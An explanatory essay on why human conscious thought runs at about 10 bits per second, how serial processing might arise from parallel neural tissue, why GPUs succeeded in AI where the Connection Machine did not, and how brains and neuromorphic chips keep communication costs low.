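Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. But for conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". Sauerbrei and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

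Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high rates, put a number on posture. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each 10 positions and sampled them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

This estimate could be too high because it treats every joint position as equally likely at every moment, while an elbow is nearly always close to where it was a tenth of a second ago. It could also be too low, because the body can move in more than 200 independent ways and 10 positions per joint is coarse.

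Even for speech, the information rate depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Much of the information in the sounds is redundant once a listener knows the language.

In the Rubik's cube example, the estimate counts only the solver's decisions about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use, which a skilled solver makes a few times a second. Each turn also needs precise work from muscles, joints and touch, but these adjustments are not counted because they carry out a decision already made. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, concludes that 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their goals and choices, while the body and lower parts of the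 nervous system handle the rest. On this reading, Sauerbrei's objection is compatible with the estimate, because the missing signals belong to the fast, parallel control that carries out slow decisions.

Jiang leaves open whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches their behaviour. Existing measurements can't show whether they do, because each relies on something a person did or reported.

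### Why would so many neurons decide so slowly?

Zheng and Meister reject the common explanation that neurons are so unreliable that the brain needs large numbers of them for each simple operation. A single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can. The retina also has little duplication, with just one neuron of each type covering each point in the visual field.

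A shortage of neurons for making decisions is no more convincing an explanation. One realistic simulation of a decision circuit used only 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, used 650,000 units, about the number of neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly steers, courts and finds food with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning, has at least 5,000 times as many.

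Evolution may offer a better answer. Early animals probably used their nervous systems to steer towards food and away from danger. They could move in only one direction at a time, so they had little use for following several paths at once, and human thought may have inherited this restriction. Memory champions often store a list by imagining a walk along a familiar route, which fits the idea. But the explanation is incomplete, because an animal choosing between two routes would still gain from weighing both at once, as a chess player would.

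According to Scientific American, the two biologists also suspect that the prefrontal cortex needs its billions of neurons to switch between tasks and combine information from different circuits. In their paper they speculate that it contains thousands of small modules, each for one "microtask", though nobody has yet found them. A driver, for instance, checks the road, the dashboard and the mirrors in turn, and each requires different processing. If they are right, the cortex would hold a great many skills but use only a few at any moment.

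### How parallel tissue can produce serial thought

If the brain has many modules, something must make them take turns. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) used a network of spiking neurons to simulate one way this could happen. Their co-author Stanislas Dehaene is known for work on "global workspace" theory, in which conscious thought makes one piece of information available to the whole brain.

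In the model, many sensory processors work in parallel. A network called the router connects them to the neurons that trigger movements, linking the input and response needed for each task. The router makes the system flexible because it can combine existing parts for a new task, but it handles only one task at a time. If a letter arrives while the router is busy with a tone, the sensory neurons process the letter immediately and a memory buffer holds the result until the router is free. The response to the letter is therefore late, as it is in people. Handling one task at a time also avoids mix-ups, because with two connections open the tone might trigger the response meant for the letter.

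Gisiger and Kerszberg (2006), in *A Model for Integrating Elementary Neural Functions into Delayed-Response Behavior*, had used a similar principle. Their network has separate parts for vision, working memory and planning, and "executive" units control the signals between them. The same network can either remember a picture through a delay or recall another picture it has learned to associate with the first.

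Both are simulations, and a model can reproduce behaviour without matching the brain's wiring. Some independent evidence supports a shared central process. *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* describes this process as gathering information from many modules, lasting a few hundred milliseconds and preventing others of its type from running at the same time. The same bottleneck may partly explain the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two images shown in quick succession. Missing an image is not a problem with choosing a movement, so the limit seems more general than the two-task experiments alone suggest.

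Such a slow step still contains a lot of parallel work. At 5 milliseconds per neuron, a 300-millisecond step can fit 60 neuron responses in a row, with a great many neurons active at each point. Ten seconds of thought would contain about 33 central steps and a sequence of up to 2,000 neuron responses. Feldman's 100-step rule covers only what people do in half a second, so it doesn't limit slow deliberation to 100 steps.

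### What a copy of the brain would look like

A machine organized like the brain would have a wide parallel layer for perception, memory and movement, and a serial process on top that combines the results to make one decision at a time. The serial process would not need different hardware. Zheng and Meister point out that the cortex has essentially the same cell types and circuits in the areas used for vision as in those used for planning.

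So the brain analogy still favours parallel machines, but it gives less reason to expect that adding processors will make them think faster. Extra processors could let each step take in more information, or could shorten a step that contains enough independent work, but the 33 steps in ten seconds of thought would still have to happen one after another.

Whether an engineer would want to copy the serial process depends on why humans have it. If it is an evolutionary leftover from steering through the sea, a machine can do without it, as chess programs do when they divide a search among processors. But if it exists because many specialised parts have to be combined into one course of action, a machine with many such parts will probably need something like it. Language models that write out their reasoning already do billions of multiplications in parallel within each serial step.

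## Why did graphics processors succeed in AI where the Connection Machine did not?

Graphics processors succeeded mainly because sales to video game players paid for their development and because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, in which a chip can use each number many times after fetching it once. The Connection Machine, the best-known massively parallel computer of the 1980s, never had a mass market. It had up to 65,536 processors, compared with a few hundred cores in each of the graphics cards that first succeeded in AI, but its processors were weak and slow to exchange data.

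### A million processors and a sorting network

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated that the standard computer in AI laboratories was about a million times too slow to match a human brain. A small computer of nearly the same power cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He expected the price to fall a thousandfold within ten years.

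Separate computers would be little use unless they could exchange data. Wiring each of a million processors to every other would take 999,999 wires per processor. Moravec instead proposed a sorting network, using a design by the computer scientist Kenneth Batcher. It is a fixed arrangement of small switches, each of which takes in two messages, compares their addresses and puts them in order. After enough rounds, the messages are sorted by address, and the network can deliver each one to the right processor. If several messages have the same address, the network delivers the one with the highest priority and notifies the other senders that theirs failed.

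Each processor could send a message every quarter of a microsecond, and each message would take a microsecond to get through, so four waves of messages would be in the network at any time. The switching hardware per processor grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Going from a thousand processors to a million doubles the logarithm, so each processor needs only four times as much switching hardware. Moravec concluded that even with a million processors, the network would cost no more than the processors.

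That calculation covers the switches but not the length of the wires between them. Daniel Hillis, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the wires were the main problem. In his 1981 paper *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, he argued that they had come to account for most of a computer's cost, space and time. Most wires had to be short because a machine with hundreds of millions of components had no room for long ones.

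### A processor for every fact

Hillis (1981) opened *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)* with the paradox that programs "become slow as they become smart". Many AI programs of the time stored knowledge as a semantic network, in which nodes stand for things and links for the relations between them. To find Clyde's colour, a program might follow one link recording that Clyde is an elephant and another recording that elephants are grey. A serial machine examines links one at a time, so a search often takes longer as the network grows. Programs with a few hundred facts already took minutes to make decisions that were needed in seconds, and Hillis reckoned that with a few million facts they would take years.

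A faster processor would not be enough. In a supercomputer the size of a six-inch cube, a signal needs about a nanosecond to get from one corner to the other, and a machine with a one-nanosecond cycle would be less than a hundred times faster than those of 1981. (Engineers later got past a nanosecond by shrinking the whole processor onto a chip much smaller than six inches.)

Hillis wanted to give every node and link its own small processor and memory. A question could then spread along all the links at once. The total work would still grow with the number of facts, but the time would depend mainly on the longest chain of links the machine had to follow. Each cell would hold about 150 bits. It would connect to only three others, so a concept with many links would need a tree of cells. A concept with 1,024 links would take 1,023 cells, but a message could get from the top of the tree to any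 link in about ten steps.

The 1981 design was intended for a few operations on semantic networks, and Hillis said it was not meant to be a general-purpose parallel computer. The ambition soon grew, and his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1985), opened with the prospect of a thinking machine that could perform the functions of a human mind.

### How the machine passed messages

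In the 1981 design, each chip had wires only to its four nearest neighbours. A message carried an address such as "up two and over five", and each cell on the route passed it one step closer. In a square grid of a million cells, a message between opposite corners would take 1,998 steps. Hillis knew that a hypercube, a cube with many more than three dimensions, would give shorter routes, but thought it impossible to build because "it would have been all wires".

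The machine that reached customers five years later used a hypercube. Tucker and Robertson describe its design in *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*. Thinking Machines, founded in 1983 to build it, put 16 processors on each chip, so a full CM-1 had 65,536 processors but only 4,096 chips to wire together. Each chip had a 12-bit address and connections to the 12 chips whose addresses differed from its own in one bit. By correcting one wrong bit at a time, a message could reach any chip in at most 12 hops, compared with up to 126 on a 64 by 64 grid. The CM-1 also had a grid, because sending data to neighbours in a regular pattern was about six times faster that way.

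Each processor handled one bit at a time and had 512 bytes of memory. All the processors carried out the same instruction, although any of them could skip it. Adding two 32-bit numbers took about 24 microseconds, but the full machine did more than 65,000 such additions at once. The CM-2, which went on sale in 1987, had sixteen times as much memory and optional chips for floating-point arithmetic, one for every 32 processors.

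Tucker and Robertson, who worked for Thinking Machines, rate a full CM-2 at 2,500 MIPS on 32-bit numbers, or 26 microseconds per operation for each processor. Sending a 32-bit number to a neighbour took about 96 microseconds, long enough for about four additions, and sending one to an arbitrary processor typically took 600, long enough for about 23. The machine exceeded 20 billion operations per second on formulas that each processor could evaluate alone, but typically reached only a little over five billion when multiplying two matrices with about 4,000 rows and columns, which required processors to exchange data.

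In *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System*, another report from the company, Stanfill (1987) called communication the dominant problem in designing such machines. In *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?*, Hillis (1992) wrote that early sceptics had been wrong to fear that most communication patterns would force the processors to take turns. But the communication system was still the most expensive and complex part of the machine.

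### Moravec's robot map

Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 and tried to run a robot's mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. Each sensor reading gave evidence about where objects were along a line of sight, and the program added this evidence to a grid that represented the space around the robot.

In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled trying half a dozen ways to fit the program onto the machine. This was difficult because the program used two grids and kept having to line them up differently. Moravec did not say what the grids held, but one presumably held the sensor readings and the other the map, so their alignment would change whenever the robot moved or turned. Every processor can send its data in the same direction if one grid only has to slide past the other, but rotating a grid requires different cells to send their data different distances.

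Because of these communication delays, Moravec never got more than about 40 effective MIPS. The workstation on his desk, a Sparc-2, delivered 20. Two workstations would have done the same job more cheaply, without the odd style of programming or the wait for machine time.

Even apart from communication delays, Moravec's CM-2 had clearly lost most of its lead over ordinary chips. It had 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of the full number, so by Tucker and Robertson's rating it should have reached about 156 MIPS on 32-bit numbers. The program lost roughly three quarters of that, but even without delays the machine would have matched only about eight of the workstations. MIPS figures for such different computers are only roughly comparable.

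This is one user's recollection, six years later, of a single program. Moravec said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories were used very little. He added that the machine was very good at cellular automata and at calculations that divide a solid object into small pieces, both of which fit naturally onto a grid.

Some less regular problems ran well too. In chip layout, a program can look for an arrangement of parts that keeps the wires short by repeatedly swapping parts, wherever they are on the chip. Tucker and Robertson report that laying out 15,000 parts took between 100 and 360 hours on a conventional computer and less than two on a full Connection Machine.

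The US Census Bureau had to sort 28 million written answers about people's jobs into 232 industries and 504 occupations, and it tried using the Connection Machine for this. According to Hillis, an expert system (a program built from hand-written rules) took sixteen programmer-years to write and could handle about half of the forms. The program on the Connection Machine compared each answer with 100,000 that people had already classified. It took less than a twentieth of the effort to write and classified a larger share of the forms. The extra computing let a simple method based on examples beat carefully written rules, as later happened in much of AI.

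### Neural networks on the Connection Machine

*Network learning on the connection machine* (1987), by Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg, describes the first program to train a neural network on the machine. It used back-propagation, which runs an example forward through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards to find how much to change each weight. The test network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. The machine could simulate networks with up to 16 million links at nearly twice the speed of the Cray-2, a leading supercomputer. Communication between processors limited its speed more than the speed of the processors themselves.

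A machine with ten processors soon trained a neural network faster than the Connection Machine. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) trained NETtalk on Warp, which cost about $350,000 and had its processors in a row, each linked to the next. Warp handled 17 million connections per second, against 2.6 million for a CM-1 with 16,384 processors. Including start-up, Warp finished in under a minute and the CM-1 in about eight minutes. This was not the Connection Machine's best performance, since a faster CM-2 already existed and a full-size CM-1 could reach 13 million connections per second on a larger network. But the Connection Machine program gave each connection's weight its own processor, and NETtalk had only 13,826 connections, so more processors would not have helped.

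The researchers' first program for Warp split the network into ten parts. Each processor had to fetch a weight from memory every time it used one, and these fetches limited its speed. In the second program, each of nine processors simulated the whole network on ten different examples, while the tenth processor updated the weights. The weights streamed down the row, and each processor used a weight for all ten of its examples before the next one arrived, so each weight was used for 90 examples in one trip through the machine. This method changes the weights only after a batch of examples instead of after each one, but a single change is usually so small that the delay makes little difference.

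Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues used a similar idea in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*. They put many copies of a network on the machine, gave each copy different examples and arranged the data so that processors mostly sent messages to their neighbours. Communication still took about a third of the time. They measured 2.5 million weight updates per second on 4,096 processors and calculated that a full machine would reach 40 million, which is more than twice Warp's speed but with 6,500 times as many processors.

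The Connection Machine fared worse in the same comparison against a machine with stronger processors. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) trained NETtalk on the GF11, an experimental IBM computer, at 900 million connections per second with 356 processors working. That is about 2.5 million per processor, so a single GF11 processor did roughly as much as 4,096 of the CM-2's, though on a different network. Neural networks suited parallel hardware but did not need a separate processor for every weight.

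### Ordinary chips catch up

Moravec thought the Connection Machine was an especially large example of a common mistake. Robotics laboratories had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for jobs such as vision. Getting the hardware and software to work well enough always took about five years, and by then ordinary computers could do the job for less.

Hillis argued for parallel machines on economic grounds. By his figures, a mainframe that executed 40 million instructions per second in 1992 might cost $10 million, and a workstation a tenth as fast only $100,000, so ten times the speed cost a hundred times as much. In 1967 the reverse was true, and Amdahl could argue that a single large machine was the better buy. But Hillis's figures were as good an argument for buying a hundred workstations, which people could use for other work during the day. Moravec ran learning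 programs on a few dozen workstations over holidays, sometimes for weeks.

Thinking Machines moved in the same direction. Its CM-5 connected Sparc processors, the type found in workstations, through a more flexible network. Moravec thought it would have been more useful to AI researchers, but even the smallest CM-5 cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, similarly argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that specialised chips throughout the period had little time to earn back their development costs, because general-purpose processors kept getting faster. She estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s had no consumer market, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran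 out.

In the 1998 exchange, Moravec agreed with the systems architect Dan Clemmensen that special chips sometimes win, and gave modems and "the graphics hardware now augmenting processors" as examples. He added that even there the advantage might not last. He was right about telephone modems, whose work was already moving into software because faster processors could handle a telephone signal with time to spare. But graphics chips kept their lead, because game players kept paying for more detailed pictures.

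### Graphics cards

Researchers were trying out neural networks on graphics processors by 2004, and by 2009 the gains were already large. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280, a desktop card with 240 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, with a 3.16-gigahertz dual-core processor. The comparison used networks that learn the structure of pictures without labels.

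The graphics card was 12 to 72 times faster than the ordinary processor, and the largest networks gained the most. For a network with 45 million weights to adjust, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the ordinary processor took more than a day. For networks that processed a picture as many overlapping patches, the gain was only about tenfold, because the work consisted of many small matrix operations instead of a few large ones.

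Communication was a problem for GPUs too. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving the numbers on and off the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. They warned that standard learning methods needed redesigning to fit a GPU.

Google was still using ordinary processors on a huge scale in 2012. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, trained on 10 million images for three days using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Adam Coates and colleagues called this approach "scaling out" and distinguished it from "scaling up" with GPUs. They tackled the same task with a handful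 of GPUs (four, plus two ordinary cores, according to Hooker).

AlexNet was the result that persuaded most of the field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was among its first five guesses for 81.1% of the test pictures, considerably better than any earlier system. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the researchers put half on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

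### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. It explains why GPUs do well on large matrices and much worse on other work.

Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices gives a third matrix with *n*² numbers. Each of these is the sum of *n* products, which takes *n* multiplications and about *n* additions. The whole job therefore takes 2*n*³ operations, but it involves only 3*n*² numbers: two matrices to read and one to write. At two bytes per number,

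intensity = 2*n*³ / (2 × 3*n*²) = *n*/3 operations per byte.

For *n* = 4,096, the intensity is about 1,365. It grows with the size of the matrices because each number in the first matrix takes part in *n* multiplications, one for each column of the second.

Whether 1,365 is enough depends on the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra can do roughly 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second on its Tensor Cores and read 8 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. To stay busy it needs

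2,500 trillion / 8 trillion ≈ 310 operations per byte.

At full speed, the arithmetic for the large multiplication takes about 55 microseconds and moving the data takes about 13, so the chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones. A full CM-2 would have needed almost half a minute for a multiplication of this size.

The figure of *n*/3 assumes that the chip moves each number only once. A matrix of this size takes up 34 megabytes, far more than the small memory beside each block of cores, so the chip works on square tiles that fit. After loading a tile from each matrix, it can multiply every row of one by every column of the other. With tiles of 128 by 128, the chip uses each number 128 times before fetching it again, and the larger cache that all the blocks share avoids many of the remaining fetches from main memory.

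Now suppose that the second matrix is a single column of numbers, or vector. The job takes 2*n*² operations, but the chip still has to read all *n*² numbers in the matrix. At two bytes each,

intensity = 2*n*² / (2*n*² + 4*n*) ≈ 1 operation per byte,

where the 4*n* is for reading the vector and writing the result. For *n* = 4,096, the chip needs about 4 microseconds to read the matrix and a hundredth of a microsecond for the arithmetic. More than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle, and extra cores would make no difference.

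A language model writing one text for one person is in this situation. To produce each token, the chip reads every weight it needs and uses it once. The usual remedy, which Pomerleau and colleagues found for Warp, is to use each weight on many examples before fetching the next. If the chip generates 100 texts together, it multiplies the matrix by 100 vectors and does nearly 100 operations per byte. It needs several hundred texts to reach 310 operations per byte. Each person still waits about as long for a token, but the chip serves many more people. Training has plenty of examples, and a transformer can process all the positions in each one together.

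GPUs reduced the communication problem that had slowed the Connection Machine but did not remove it. A GPU has fewer but far more powerful cores than the CM-2 had processors, shares memory among them and spends most of its time on a calculation that reuses the data it fetches. In Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, each processor passed on a number for every multiplication and addition. A GPU would probably do badly on Hillis's original task of following links through a semantic network, because it involves very little arithmetic at each link. When AI developers divide a neural network among thousands of GPUs, communication between the chips becomes a problem again.

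### Did researchers choose methods to fit the chips?

GPUs suit today's AI partly because researchers have favoured methods that GPUs run well. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the slow acceptance of deep neural networks. Researchers had back-propagation by the 1960s or 1970s, depending on which version one counts, and by 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, the type AlexNet is. But most of the field accepted deep networks only after 2012. Ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices, and in Hooker's view the parallel machines of the time didn't help, because their designers intended them for logic programming. That is true of Hillis's first design. But back-propagation ran faster on the Connection Machine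 than on a Cray-2, so unsuitable hardware cannot fully explain the delay. Price and the lack of large collections of labelled pictures, like the one AlexNet learned from, each mattered at least as much.

Capsule networks may have lost out because they did not suit the available hardware. They were meant to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which have trouble recognising rotated objects. In 2019, the Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that the unusual operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different hardware, and Hooker admits that this is hard to establish for any idea.

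Transformers are a better test because they displaced a successful rival. A recurrent network, the usual choice for language until about 2017, reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Each summary depends on the last, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many cores are free. A transformer compares every token with every other, which for 1,000 tokens means up to a million comparisons in each layer. For long texts this is much more work than updating a summary, but the comparisons don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. On a serial computer the extra work would often not be worthwhile, but on a GPU the transformer's design made training much faster. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, gives this as one of the design's main advantages and reports training its largest model in three and a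 half days on eight GPUs.

Transformers had other advantages too. The original transformer translated better than earlier systems, and a transformer can use any earlier word directly, while a recurrent network has to carry everything forward in a summary. The hardware helps explain how quickly transformers took over, but they may well have done so anyway.

What happened to recurrent networks afterwards is stronger evidence that chips influence methods. Their designers removed the feature that kept them serial. In the older type, the network multiplies its summary by some weights, adds the new input and passes the result through a curved function, which squashes large values. Because of that function, there is no general shortcut for combining two steps into one. Newer designs leave it out of the chain, so that each number *h* in the summary follows a simpler rule:

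*h*₁ = *a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁ and *h*₂ = *a*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂.

Here *a* and *b* depend on the current input but not on the previous summary. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*h*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂),

which has the same form as a single step. The chip can therefore merge the steps in pairs, as it does when adding a long list of numbers. For 1,024 tokens it gets the final summary after 10 rounds and all the intermediate ones after about 20, instead of 1,024 steps. The Connection Machine's software provided a general form of this operation, called a scan, in the 1980s.

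Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, works this way. In its successor the following year, they reorganised the calculation to consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which Tensor Cores do fastest. These networks still keep a running summary as they write text, which saves memory, but they can now train in parallel like a transformer. However, the simpler rule restricts what a network can compute in a single pass.

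*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence the design of hardware, and advises them to write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet so that manufacturers have a reason to build them. NVIDIA did follow research when it added Tensor Cores in 2017, but neural networks were already a large market by then. Chipmakers need to be confident that a method will last for years, so they mostly improve the hardware for methods that have already succeeded. Hooker gives the example of pruning, in which researchers delete individual weights that contribute little, leaving a network with scattered connections, more like a brain's. GPUs gain little from pruning because they are built for full grids of numbers, and when support for missing weights arrived in 2020, the gaps had to follow a regular pattern.

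*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise or blanks and refines all the words together over several rounds. The example is not very convincing, because GPUs are good at working on many words at once. Such hardware is a greater obstacle to methods that need long chains of small steps, each dependent on the last. Researchers have had little reason to develop these methods since 2012, so the success of GPUs is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence needs parallel hardware.

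## How do brains keep communication cheap, and do chips that copy them do better?

Brains seem to spend more energy on moving signals than on combining them. They save energy by storing memory where they use it, connecting mostly neighbouring cells and sending few signals. Chips that copy some of these features can use far less energy than a GPU when data arrives one piece at a time. Much of that advantage disappears when the GPU can process examples in batches, and none of these chips has displaced GPUs in training.

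### What signals cost

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia audited the human cortex's use of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, and estimated that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. *Brain power*, a commentary reposted by Vocal, explains that communication here means carrying information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does, while computation means turning inputs into a different output. In Levy and Calvert's account, each neuron estimates something from its inputs and expresses the estimate in the time between its spikes.

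When a signal arrives at a synapse, charged atoms flow into the receiving cell, which then uses ATP to pump them out again. Levy and Calvert counted this pumping as computation if the input was excitatory, meaning that it pushed the neuron towards firing. Their communication category covered spikes, maintaining output fibres between spikes, and recycling the packets of chemical that synapses release.

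An earlier draft, Levy and Calvert's (2020) *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that communication uses a little over 20 times as much power as computation, or more than 4 watts compared with 0.2. The final version estimates 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 for computation. The communication estimate changed little, but halving the small computation estimate nearly doubled the ratio.

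The definition of computation matters far more. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, counted only the last step as computation, in which a neuron adds up the charges that open its sodium channels and start a spike. Carrying a signal from the synapse to where the spike starts therefore counted as communication, which used 99.998% of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation. They were trying to explain why neurons seem to use over ten million times the minimum energy per bit that physics allows. Their definition is hardly neutral, because it assigns nearly all of this apparent waste to communication.

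If everything that happens in the receiving cell counts as computation, communication no longer uses much more energy than computation. In rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most synapses, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) assigns 47% of the energy to spikes and 34% to their effects in the receiving cells. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes a later budget with 20% for spikes and 50% for the effects. By this definition, spikes use 1.4 times as much energy as computation in the older budget and 0.4 times as much in the newer one. *Brain power* instead counts both spikes and their effects as communication.

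The figure of 35 therefore depends on one particular accounting method. A safer claim is that signalling as a whole uses a lot of energy. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) attributes more than 75% of the energy used by the cortex's grey matter to signalling, and notes that deep anaesthesia, which blocks signals, halves the brain's energy use.

### Wires take up space and time

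The brain's long-distance wiring is its white matter, which occupies 44% of the volume of the human cortex. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Laughlin and Sejnowski give the reason. The number of long fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, *G*, and their average length grows as its cube root. If the fibres stay equally thick, the volume of white matter, *W*, follows

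*W* ∝ *G* × *G*^(1/3) = *G*^(4/3).

Larger brains also have a slightly thicker cortex, and correcting for this lowers the exponent to about 1.23, the value measured across 59 species. A mammal with ten times as much grey matter would therefore have about 17 times as much white matter. The exact exponent is disputed, since *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* found that no single rule holds across all groups of mammals.

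Signals also take longer to travel along longer wires. At 13 metres per second, the speed quoted earlier for the optic nerve, a signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, long enough for two neurons to respond one after the other. A thin fibre without insulation might carry the signal at half a metre per second, taking 300 milliseconds to cover the same distance. That is twice as long as people need to tell whether a photograph contains an animal.

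Thicker fibres would speed up the brain's signals, but they would also take up more space and push the cells further apart. The speed of an insulated fibre rises roughly in proportion to its diameter, while its volume rises with the square of the diameter, so halving the delay takes four times the space. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

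### How the brain economises

Synapses store their own connection strengths, so the brain doesn't have to fetch them. On a chip, fetching data can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. GPUs compensate with high arithmetic intensity, which means they use data many times for each fetch. With 300 uses per fetch, the energy for fetching falls to about 4 picojoules per use, still some 200 times the energy of the addition.

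Most connections in the brain are short. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct connection at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for distant neurons. *Making BREAD* notes that a signal can still get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. Chip designers also keep most wires short, but the neural networks that run on GPUs usually connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

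Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that the energy use of GPUs grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them, and two layers of 2,000 have four million. If each neuron in a brain keeps 10,000 synapses however large the brain is, doubling the neurons only doubles the synapses. The faster growth on GPUs comes as much from the design of the networks as from the chips. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its parts for each token, avoids some of that growth on an ordinary GPU.

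Neurons are also silent most of the time. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that the energy supply of the human cortex allows an average of less than one spike per neuron per second. A few spikes can still carry a lot of information, because it matters which neurons send them. If exactly one of 100 neurons fires, there are 100 possible patterns, so the single spike carries 6.6 bits. If 50 fire, there are about 10^29 patterns, or 96 bits, but that is only 1.9 bits per spike. Silent neurons use energy too, which limits how many are worth keeping, and estimates of the best share to have active at once run from 1 to 16%. Synapses save more energy by failing to pass on between half and nine tenths of the spikes that reach them, which halves the energy use of grey matter. A GPU normally saves no time when artificial neurons are silent, because it takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other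 number.

The brain packs its wiring in three dimensions. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds 100,000 neurons, 100 million synapses and 4 kilometres of output fibre. A chip has one sheet of transistors with a few layers of wires above it. Wires can take up 90% of a chip's volume, compared with 40 to 60% of the brain's. GPU makers stack memory chips, but stacking the processors too would trap heat in the middle. The brain has less trouble with heat because it spreads about 20 watts over more than a litre.

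The brain has no global clock. A neuron fires when enough input has arrived, while a GPU uses power to distribute a clock signal that keeps its circuits in step. This saves the brain some energy, but resting neurons still have to stay charged, which takes 13% of the energy in Attwell and Laughlin's budget.

### Simulating the brain's traffic

Simulations on ordinary hardware have to move these spikes without most of the brain's ways of reducing communication. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a model of 15 billion neurons on 1,000 GPUs. The neurons fired 7.6 times per second on average, and each had only 100 input synapses. The researchers divided the neurons among the GPUs to balance computing against communication, and arranged the links so that a spike needed at most two transfers between GPUs. The simulation ran faster with this division than without it.

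An earlier report on the project, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), varied the number of synapses in a model with 1.5 billion neurons. Raising the inputs per neuron from 100 to 1,000 took more memory and therefore more GPUs, up to 1,000, and total communication time rose. Computing time also rose, because each neuron had more spikes to add up. The 2024 journal version reached 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, but with 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 550 per neuron, which is below even the low estimate of about 1,000 for a real brain.

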